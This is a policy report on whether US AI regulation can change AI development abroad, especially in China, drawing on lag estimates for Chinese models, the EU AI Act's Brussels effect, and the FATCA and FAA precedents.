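# Whether American AI regulation can shape AI development in other countries

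## The question and the ways a national rule can act abroad

Governments regulate artificial intelligence country by country, while the companies that build it sell products and buy chips across borders and learn from one another's published work. An American law binds American companies directly. Whether it also changes what foreign companies build, and how soon, is a long-running dispute in AI policy. The foreign companies in question are mostly Chinese. Stanford University's AI Index credits American organisations with 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese organisations with 35 and no other country with more than eight, according to the National Law Review. The dispute matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power, or compute, used to train them.

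One side holds that regulating American laboratories gives China the lead in AI. An American lab that must stop for a safety test loses weeks or months while Chinese labs keep working. If the best American models are only a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones, a strict enough rule eliminates that lead, and the dangerous system is still built, by a lab that American officials cannot inspect. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* (2023) quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who wanted to hold off on rules until something went wrong because "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". The essay traces this reasoning through earlier fights over privacy law and the break-up of large technology companies.

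The argument came back in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a strong new model, Kimi K3. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said such models could make the government question whether to slow Anthropic and OpenAI with pre-release reviews, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, complained that people who say China has caught up often want to argue against all AI regulation. He may be right about their motives, but we can't judge the size of the gap between Chinese and American models from those motives.

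Navigating AI Risks argued in 2023 that the American lead over China was long enough to leave room for guardrails, even if these reduced innovation somewhat. The argument relied partly on the expectation that American export controls would keep China from getting the chips for the next generation of models. Chinese labs have trained several generations since, so the argument needs updated figures.

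The other reply is that foreign labs want American customers, chips and know-how, and Washington can attach conditions to all of them, whatever the length of the lead. As evidence of this demand, Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic had all accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also gave evidence that the demand has limits. China blocks American AI services, and after Washington loosened its chip controls in late 2025, Chinese buyers had bought none of the newly permitted chips by April 2026. Beijing appears willing to accept shortages if that builds a domestic industry.

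### Four channels

A national rule can affect a foreign developer through lost sales, lost inputs, lost spillovers, or imitation by other governments.

Sales are the most familiar of these. A market-access rule sets conditions that a company must meet before it may sell or offer a product in a country, wherever the product was made. If the United States required a safety test, for example, a Chinese company would have to pass it or give up American business customers for its model. The company might also split the product, offering a compliant version in the United States and the original everywhere else. A product's divisibility is how cheaply a company can split it this way. Because the sale happens inside the country, market-access rules avoid some of the legal trouble of extraterritoriality, the application of a country's law to people or conduct outside its borders.

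A country can also restrict the inputs a lab needs to build AI, above all chips. It does this through export controls, which limit what may leave the country or pass to foreigners, and so affect supply, while market-access rules affect sales. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and sales resumed only after the US government reversed its position in July.

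Spillover is the part of foreign progress that comes from American progress, through publications, released models, copying or staff who change employers. If American labs stopped publishing their research, foreign labs would have to rediscover what they now read for free. A less obvious channel is the market in training environments, the simulated tasks used to train and score models. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, a few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and the labs that follow them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. An American slowdown would presumably shrink this second-hand market too, even if no rule mentioned it.

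Other governments may also copy the rule. If Japan and Britain adopted an American testing requirement, a Chinese lab would face it in Tokyo and London as well as in New York. The best-known example of rules spreading this way is the Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules everywhere (the de facto form) or other governments copy them (the de jure form). The legal scholar Anu Bradford has set out the conditions under which this happens.

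These channels fail under different conditions. A lab with no American customers can ignore the threat to its sales, though it may still need American chips. A lab with enough domestic or smuggled chips can keep developing AI despite an export control. The loss of spillovers affects even a lab that has never heard of the American rule, because American labs have less to pass on. The effect of imitation depends on how much the lab earns in third countries, unless Beijing itself copies the rule.

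### Product rules and process rules

A rule's effect also depends on what it regulates. A product rule concerns what a company sells, such as a refusal feature or a label. A process rule concerns how a company builds a system or uses it internally, such as tests during training or security for the weights (a model's trained parameters).

The difference matters because most product rules apply only after a lab has spent the time and money on chips, staff and experiments needed to build an advanced system. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how such a rule could leave development almost unchanged. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models tested. If American law required models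 to refuse such questions, Z.ai could add refusals at the end of training, sell the model in the United States and develop its next one as before. The rule might not even change how people use GLM-5.2, because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and people who have the weights can remove the refusals.

A product rule can delay a release or change what customers get. It changes the pace of development only if complying, or losing the market, costs the company enough money that it cuts back its research. The other ways to change the pace are to regulate the development work itself, through a process rule, or to cut off the chips or knowledge it needs.

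Not every process rule slows a lab, though. In *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a short post on a forum for the effective altruism community, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) sorted American measures by their effect on speed. He wrote that strong regulation of large training runs would slow American labs, while incident reporting and clearer liability for harms would slow them little or not at all. Limits on publishing research and sharing weights would slow foreign labs more than American ones. He also counted security standards among the measures that slow foreign progress, because they reduce the spillover to foreign labs, although American labs bear the cost.

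Congress could apply a process rule to a Chinese lab by making compliance a condition of sale in the United States. The lab would find it harder to limit compliance to its American version than it would with a required refusal feature, because a lab normally trains a large model once and serves every country from the same run. But the lab could keep its best model out of the United States and offer a weaker one there. American officials would also need a way to check what happened inside a data centre in China, whereas they can test a finished product without anyone's permission.

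### The questions on which the answer depends

Stein-Perlman's post mainly lists what someone would need to know to judge how much harm an American rule does by slowing American labs relative to foreign ones. He uses "China" to mean any foreign state, including Canada.

Part of the list concerns how large the relative slowdown would be:

- How much does the rule slow progress at all, and how far do the leading labs already do what it requires? Where they already comply, the rule costs little time, but it does not add much safety either.
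- Would China follow the rule voluntarily (he thought this very unlikely), or could the United States extend it abroad?
- How much does American progress feed Chinese progress, through published research or leaked insights?

The rest concerns how bad a relative slowdown would be:

- How far behind is China, and how long would it take to catch up, given its access to chips and cloud computing, legal or otherwise, and its commitment to frontier AI?
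- How much safer are the leading American labs than the leading Chinese ones? His impression was "a lot".
- Is it safer to have fewer labs at the frontier, in fewer jurisdictions, and how much worse would it be for China to control powerful AI?
- Could an American lab escape the rule by moving abroad?
- Would Washington repeal the rule once the lead began to shrink, and would it be better to save the lead for a stricter rule later?
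- Does a long lead help the top labs to coordinate, and would the rule make China more or less inclined to join an international agreement?

He called two of these particularly important, whether the United States can extend its rules abroad and whether labs can effectively move, and asked readers who knew the answers to tell him. The answers determine whether an American rule in practice binds only those who stay in America. One reader, Lukas Gloor, pointed out that a lab that moves its staff still has to find compute somewhere. Gloor thought Canada and Mexico were plausible sites for very large data centres, but that Canada might well adopt a reasonable American rule if Washington pressed for it. This would make it harder to escape the rule by moving, though it is more a guess about governments than a finding.

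Stein-Perlman concluded that Washington should avoid slowing the leading labs much. He added that he would reconsider if foreign labs turned out to be further behind than he believed, or American labs less safe by comparison. Several groups now measure how far behind foreign labs are.

### How far behind Chinese labs are

The most fully documented estimates come from CAISI. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). CAISI used a method from exam scoring in which each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimated the capabilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard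 sets of test tasks), then compared the dates at which American and Chinese models reached the same level.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if the Chinese model solves it half the time.

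DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, compared with eight in CAISI's evaluation. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro is more believable because developers can tune models to public tests and choose which results to report, while CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance.

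The lag was shorter for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called GLM-5.2 as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic, only weeks after he had put the American lead at six to nine months. His earlier estimate fits the measurements better, since GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, slightly below DeepSeek's model.

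Three other publications give estimates for open-weight models, a category that Chinese labs lead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability using both short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one index and keeps a separate index for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), counts the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed frontier models had already reached.

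| Source and date | Chinese model | What the tests cover | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics | About 6 months, from release dates |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
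| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmark scores | 93 days, about 3 months |

The tests in the table change along with the dates, so the drop from eight months to three does not show that the lead shrank. Groups that repeated their own measurements disagree about the trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models across all abilities at around three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026. It also found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, never less than four months and at one point 14.

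Raschka's figure of three months is the newest and shortest, and it may somewhat understate the Chinese model's lag. Mowshowitz thought that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and put it at least four months behind, with six as his median guess. He also said the months are "denser now", meaning that when progress speeds up, the same number of months covers a larger difference in ability. Comparisons of release dates also leave out systems that American labs have built but not released.

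A lag in months also doesn't measure how fast the follower would move alone. Lohn described two different races, in which American companies pursue the most capable system at any cost and Chinese companies pursue the widest reach through cheap models that are good enough for most uses. If Chinese labs owe much of their speed to American work, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay.

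## The EU AI Act and the Brussels effect

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and covers models built anywhere if their developers offer them in Europe, so it tests whether a market-access rule can change AI development abroad. When the EU's member governments approved the law, they said it could set a global standard (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). This was plausible because companies outside the EU had already adopted its rules on chemicals and privacy.

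### Bradford's five conditions

The theory behind this hope comes from Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and a shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014). Bradford built on an older observation about California. A company that wants to sell there must meet the state's strict consumer and environmental standards, and it often finds it cheaper to make everything to those standards than to run two production lines. Bradford identified five conditions under which a single government could have this influence over the whole world.

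A government needs a large market for its rules to influence foreign companies, but its influence on a particular company depends on how much that company sells there compared with its sales at home and in third countries. An EU directive on recycling old cars had almost no effect on American carmakers, which sold virtually no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese carmakers sold many there and adjusted to the directive.

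A jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to shut out companies that break them. It must want strict standards too, because only the strictest rule can become the global one. A company that meets that rule can usually sell under the laxer ones as well.

The fourth condition is that the rule applies to an inelastic target, which Bradford defines as one that can't easily move away from the rule. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU decides about toys or food. Capital is more mobile. If the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could take their business to another financial centre.

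When these four conditions hold, a foreign company has good reason to obey the rule in Europe, but no reason yet to obey it anywhere else. That depends on the fifth condition, non-divisibility. Bradford gives three reasons why a company may be unable to split its product or conduct between markets:

- Splitting can cost too much. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the goods.
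- The law can make splitting impossible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion takeover of Honeywell in 2001, the deal died everywhere, although both companies were American and the American authorities had cleared it. Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another.
- The technology can make it difficult. Google struggled to isolate the data it collected in Europe, so it changed its practices worldwide.

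Concern for their reputation can also lead firms to follow EU rules worldwide, even when they could easily offer a separate version for Europe. In the 2021 interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said that some firms can't risk signalling to customers elsewhere that they care less about them than about Europeans.

Companies can easily vary many products and practices by country, though. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and a company can pay different wages in each country where it has staff. Bradford also noted that technical obstacles may not last, because a strict rule gives companies a reason to develop products that they can adapt to each market.

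Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turned the fifth condition into a comparison of profits. A company that has decided to stay in Europe will sell its EU-compliant version elsewhere too if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

Here R₁ is what the company would earn outside the EU from the compliant version, and V₁ is the part of the compliance cost that grows with sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate, non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that separate version, and D is the cost of developing and maintaining a second product. The fixed cost of meeting the EU's rules doesn't appear because the company has already paid it. The company sells one version everywhere when the revenue it gives up by doing so, plus the extra compliance cost on its sales, is less than F + D.

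### What companies did about EU privacy law

Supporters of the AI Act most often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies that handle the data of people in the EU, wherever their offices are, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere, both of which the GDPR created. At least six countries had adopted similar rules by 2022. Some had a commercial motive. After Japan raised its privacy standards, for example, the EU allowed personal data to flow there with fewer formalities.

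Companies still split their services where doing so cost little. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Infosecurity Magazine's *More Than 1.5 Billion Facebook Users Moved Beyond the Long Arm* reported that Facebook was moving more than 1.5 billion users outside the EU from terms under Irish law to terms under American law. Facebook answered that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere. But Sarkar noted in *Facebook will move the data of 1.5 billion users* that Mark Zuckerberg, speaking to the US Senate, had mentioned the GDPR's "controls" but not its "protections". A user in Brazil might see the same settings as a user in Spain without having the same legal rights. In January 2021 WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, introduced a new privacy policy and applied some of its most criticised parts only outside Europe.

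Privacy was also a favourable case for the theory. Companies collect data at the start of building a product, so if they handle European data under separate rules, they need separate systems from then on. Most of the compliance cost is fixed. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that these features accounted for much of the GDPR's influence on companies, and warned against assuming that AI rules would share them.

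### The forecast for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung based their August 2022 forecast on the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. That draft applied most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, which the Commission expected to make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Estimates of the added development cost ran from 6% to 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, large enough that most big companies would pay to stay in it.

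They then asked how early in development a company would have to create a separate European version, which they called "early forking". A developer chooses data, trains a model, adapts it to a task (fine-tuning) and builds an interface around it. A rule about training data might force the developer to train two models, whereas a rule about labelling a chatbot requires only a line of text, which the developer can show to Europeans alone. Tesla had similarly used a software update in 2019 to limit driver-assistance features in Europe, leaving cars elsewhere unchanged.

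| Part of the draft Act | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products already under EU safety rules | Likely | Companies design one product for the world, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Training a second model is expensive, but fine-tuning one may be enough |
| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Some platforms are international, but employers' needs differ by region |
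| Labels on chatbots and generated images | Likely for some, but weak | Labels are cheap to limit to Europe, though customers elsewhere may like them |
| Credit scoring, policing and other regional uses | Unlikely | Suppliers already work country by country |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Companies can drop the product in Europe and sell it elsewhere |

Among the duties on high-risk systems, they expected those on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread most readily. A company that has fixed a security flaw in its European product has little reason to leave it in versions sold elsewhere. Rules on training data could spread too, unless regulators read them as requiring European data for European systems, which would force companies to build separate versions.

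The forecast also covered ways the effect could fail. Companies might launch elsewhere first and bring a product to Europe later, or never. Most Chinese technology companies did not operate abroad, and those that did often already had separate products, as ByteDance did with TikTok. Siegmann and Anderljung also expected research to move out of the EU if the law regulated it regardless of whether a product reached the market. Such rules would not meet Bradford's fourth condition, because laboratories, unlike European customers, could leave.

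### What the Act requires of models built abroad

That draft classified each system by its intended purpose. As Almada and Radu (2024) explain in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, this approach did not suit large language models, which have no single purpose and which other companies build into their own products. Lawmakers therefore added separate duties for general-purpose models to the final law, the change that matters most for frontier AI.

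These duties attach when a provider places a model on the EU market, which under the Act's preamble can include offering it through online access or downloads. Article 2 covers providers inside and outside the Union, so a model offered in the EU comes under the same rules whether it was trained in Paris, California or Hangzhou. The same article exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a foreign lab that never offers its model in Europe has no duties under the Act for training it.

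Once a lab offers the model, some of its duties concern how it built the model. Every provider must publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. Providers must also keep technical documentation of training and testing, and give other companies the information they need to build on the model. These last two duties do not apply to most open-weight models under free licences.

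The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Open-weight models are not exempt from these duties. In this report's terms, the tests and the information for customers are closer to product rules, while the duties on security, copyright and documentation of training are process rules. But the EU can enforce all of them only because providers want to sell in Europe.

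The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The better-known maximum of 7% applies to banned uses. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to say much about how foreign labs respond to the threat of fines.

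Enforcement of the GDPR is a reason for caution. Siegmann and Anderljung reported that regulators had issued 990 fines by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. But a civil-liberties group found that the Irish regulator, which is responsible for several of the largest American companies, had left 98% of the major cases referred to it unresolved. The Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a single national regulator can't hold up those cases.

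The high-risk duties, which were the core of the 2022 forecast, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The proposal did not change the starting dates for general-purpose models. Much of what Siegmann and Anderljung predicted therefore concerns rules that companies have had little chance to apply.

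### How foreign developers responded

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but would have to show compliance in some other way. The first list of signatories, published that August, included no Chinese developers.

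Signing a code is weak evidence that the Act changed what a lab does. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf cites Anthropic as an example of a company that voluntarily extends EU rules to its worldwide operations. But Anthropic had already published its own policy on testing and securing dangerous models in September 2023, before the Act was final. Siegmann and Anderljung suspected as early as 2022 that some leading models already met many of the draft Act's requirements. If a code mostly describes what a lab already does, the law may keep the lab from backsliding, which has some value, but it does little to change how the lab trains its next model.

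Several American companies kept products out of Europe for a time, though the AI Act was seldom the stated reason. Google opened its chatbot Bard to EU users in July 2023, months after its American launch, because the Irish privacy regulator had raised questions. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU, citing a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its main dispute there was over privacy law. Meta then wrote the restriction into its licences, and the one for Llama 4, released in April 2025, does not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use the multimodal models directly.

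Meta trained one set of models and changed who could use them, so it did not need a separate European model. Running two versions is expensive if they must split early in development, but that expense doesn't matter to a company willing to give up the European release. In Bradford's scheme, such a company fails the first condition, market size, before the fifth becomes relevant.

Chinese developers have used the same method. The licence of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from November 2024, excludes the European Union. DeepSeek went further when Italy's privacy regulator questioned it in January 2025, replying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek continued to release models. That dispute concerned the GDPR, which has a wider reach than the AI Act and years of case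 law.

Corporate disclosures offer more favourable evidence. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, and more of these were based in the United States than in any other country. This shows that foreign companies are paying attention, but not how many changed a product, and mentioning a law in a report takes little effort. The sample also covers companies that use AI, most of which never train a frontier model.

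None of these works identifies a training run that a lab outside Europe cancelled, delayed or redesigned because of the Act, or measures any change in the pace of foreign research. Labs usually keep such decisions secret, so there may be unreported cases. But the documented responses all concern paperwork, licences, release dates and the choice of countries, and a foreign lab can make all these changes without delaying its next advance in capability.

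### The dispute over copycat laws

The Act would affect foreign labs more if other governments copied it, but few have so far. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, found that Peru had passed laws resembling the Act, though analysts doubted that it had the means to enforce them. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended. Industry pressure weakened some provisions of Brazil's bill before the Senate approved it in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

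South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but not its obligations. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry, without an outside audit. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, which is negligible for a large AI company. Japan, Britain, Australia and Singapore chose lighter approaches, and Switzerland decided to amend its existing laws. Norway is adopting the EU Act, but it already takes much of its market law from the EU.

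Bologa offers several explanations. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text that even EU lawyers find hard to follow, and start-ups face its costs before they have sold anything. Privacy was also an easier subject because almost every government agreed that it needed protecting, while many see more benefit than danger in AI.

Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, expected the Act to have less influence than the GDPR for related reasons. Many countries lack the experts to apply its rules on general-purpose models, and others want their own approach. Companies that might once have lobbied for a uniform rule may lobby against this one. Almada did find some imitation. American lawyers described Colorado's AI law, for example, as influenced by the EU.

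Almada and Radu doubt how strict the Act is. The EU's member states have not given it a general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act as a product-safety law. Product-safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works tolerably well for faulty machines, but much less well for discrimination or for small intrusions that add up over years. A country that protects fundamental rights directly may end up stricter than the EU, and a company that complies with the Act would have more to do there. Almada and Radu fear that governments that copy the Act will also copy this weakness, which is the "side effect" in their title.

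Their argument is stronger for job-screening software than for frontier models. They considered the rules on models with systemic risk stricter than those of other jurisdictions in early 2024, and harder to avoid. Providers of ordinary systems can sometimes declare that their systems are not high-risk, but this is harder for providers of large models because the amount of computing used to train a model can determine whether the stricter rules apply. They also thought such models would be hard to split into separate versions for different markets, since many smaller companies build on the same few. Overall, they expected a limited Brussels effect, mainly in high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

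Defenders of the Act have two good replies. The first is that it is too early to judge the Act's influence. Bologa accepts that a single serious accident could lead governments to look for a ready-made law, and the EU would have one. The second is that companies often follow EU rules worldwide even when their own governments don't change their laws, as Bradford stressed in the original article. A count of copycat laws can't refute that claim. The Brussels Times article relies on it in arguing that companies will find one system of AI governance simpler and safer than several. This may well be right for record-keeping and risk management, where Siegmann and Anderljung also expected it.

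Crum thinks the AI Act fits what political scientists call experimentalist governance better than it fits a model of one rule-setter with many followers. In experimentalist governance, regulators face a problem that none of them knows how to solve, and they watch one another and borrow what seems to work. Crum sees the Act this way because much of it sets out procedures and leaves the substance for later. On this view, the EU and other countries would adopt parts of one another's laws. A Chinese lab would then face requirements that overlap from country to country rather than a single foreign standard.

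### The United States measured against the five conditions

Bradford's conditions are general, and in the 2021 interview she said a similar effect could emerge from Washington. The United States has one of the largest markets in the world for almost anything, but Bradford looks at how much each company depends on that market. A European or Canadian lab that hopes to sell to American businesses would find it very hard to stay out. A Chinese lab with most of its customers at home has much less to lose, like the American carmakers that sold almost nothing in Europe.

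Bradford also counts the United States among the few governments with the capacity to regulate globally. American officials at CAISI already test Chinese models. They are better able to enforce product rules than process rules, because they would have to check compliance with process rules inside China.

The United States has fallen short on strictness. Until the 1980s it set the world's standards for consumer and environmental protection, and European firms adjusted to them. Since then the EU has usually had the stricter rules, which is why Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" in AI unlikely. Because the strictest rule prevails, a new American law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act would add nothing for a lab that already meets the EU's rules unless it required more on some point. Congress can at least change how strict its rules are more quickly than it can change the size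 of a market.

Whether the target of an American AI rule can move abroad depends on how Congress writes the rule. American customers will stay in America, so a condition on selling to them is hard to escape. Developers could more easily avoid a rule that applied only to training runs on American soil, by training elsewhere. Bradford's example of this risk is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set very strict standards for companies listed on American stock exchanges. Scholars disagree about whether it raised standards worldwide or drove foreign companies to list in other countries.

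The last condition, non-divisibility, is easier to meet for rules about training, since labs seldom train a large model twice. But a developer can train one model and withhold it from a market, as Meta and Tencent have done in Europe. Fewer labs would withhold a model from the United States, because American customers are worth more to most of them than European ones. Those that did would be the labs with the fewest American sales. Among the labs at issue in the debate over American regulation, these are mostly the Chinese ones whose progress worries American policymakers.

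## Two American rules that changed conduct abroad: bank reporting and aviation safety

A foreign company can escape most market-access rules by staying out of the market, as Meta and Tencent did when their licences excluded European users. Two American rules, one for foreign banks and one for the government agencies that supervise foreign airlines, made staying out too expensive for nearly everyone. Both changed how these organisations worked at home, not just what they sold to Americans, so they are close precedents for an American rule on how foreign labs build AI.

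### A tax on banks that do not report

Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010 to catch Americans who hid money in foreign accounts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, had little power to make a bank in Zurich or Singapore report its customers, so Congress taxed payments from the United States to foreign banks, which it had the power to tax.

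Under section 1471 of the U.S. Code's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, anyone who makes such a payment to a foreign bank must withhold 30% of it unless the bank has an agreement with the US Treasury. In that agreement the bank promises to:

- find out which of its accounts belong to Americans, or to foreign companies with substantial American owners;
- report those accounts every year, with the holder's name, address and tax number, the balance, and the money paid in and out;
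- withhold 30% of American payments that it passes on to clients who refuse to identify themselves, or to banks without an agreement;
- ask clients to waive any local law that forbids the reporting, and close the accounts of those who won't.

Foreign investors stood to lose from the tax because they had previously paid little on such income. According to the *Technical Explanation of the "Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2009"* (2009), by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, the official rate was already 30%, but Congress had exempted most interest in 1984, most gains on securities went untaxed, and treaties usually cut the rate on dividends to 15%. A bank that had received $5 million a year in tax-free interest on American bonds would now keep $3.5 million. The new law also covered the proceeds of sales, so a bank that sold bonds for $100 million could lose $30 million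 even if it had made no profit. The Treasury postponed the tax on sale proceeds and in 2018 proposed dropping it, but by then most financial centres had complied.

A bank could not avoid the tax by dropping its American clients because, as the National Law Review explained, the tax applied to payments on the bank's own American securities as well as its customers'. A bank with no American clients still had to follow Treasury procedures to show that it had none, unless the Treasury exempted banks of its kind. A bank also could not move its American clients into one subsidiary and ignore the rule in the others, because the duties extended to every financial institution in a group linked by more than 50% ownership. Routing the money through a bank that complied would not help, since that bank had to withhold the tax itself. Congress had in effect barred banks from following the rule in only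 part of their business. A bank could still escape the tax by giving up American investments, but few could find another market of that size.

Many banks still could not comply because their countries' privacy or bank-secrecy laws barred them from handing over the data. Their governments signed agreements with the United States that, according to the IRS's *FATCA information for governments*, remove these legal obstacles and reduce the burden on banks. In the more common version, banks report to their own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS. Some agreements are reciprocal, so the partner government also receives data on its own taxpayers' American accounts.

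FM magazine's *Six more countries sign FATCA agreements with US* (2013) counted 18 signed agreements in December 2013. A few months later, one announcement raised the official count from 26 to 48, according to International Tax Review's *Clarity behind US move to add 22 jurisdictions to FATCA list*. The table in the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* now lists 113 jurisdictions. The Treasury treats about 100 of these agreements as having taken effect on 30 June 2014, the day before withholding began. They include China's, which was agreed "in substance" but never signed. Russia is not on the list, but banks in countries without an agreement can register directly with the IRS. Other governments also copied the idea. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a similar reporting standard for its members and others, but the United States has not joined it.

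Foreign banks bore much of the law's cost because they had to pay to search their records for American owners. Some banks closed accounts held by Americans living abroad because they decided the accounts were not worth the trouble. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on the law and was still not ready to enforce it. The threat of withholding had changed banks' conduct long before the IRS could make full use of the data.

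### How the FAA rates foreign regulators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, began assessing other countries' aviation authorities after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. The programme rates each authority, not individual airlines, against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Countries accepted these standards when they joined the Chicago Convention on civil aviation.

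The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes the procedure. An airline applies to the US Department of Transportation to fly to the United States or to codeshare with an American airline, which means that one airline sells seats on another's flights under its own name. The department then asks the FAA about the airline's home regulator. If the FAA needs to see for itself, it sends inspectors and an aviation lawyer, usually for a week, with a published checklist. The checklist covers eight elements:

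- the country's aviation laws
- its operating regulations
- the organisation of the authority
- the training of its staff
- its technical guidance
- its licensing of airlines and crews
- its surveillance of them
- its handling of safety problems

If the inspectors find failings, the foreign authority can present its corrections in final discussions before the FAA decides. The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it meets the standards on all eight elements and Category 2 if it fails on any of them.

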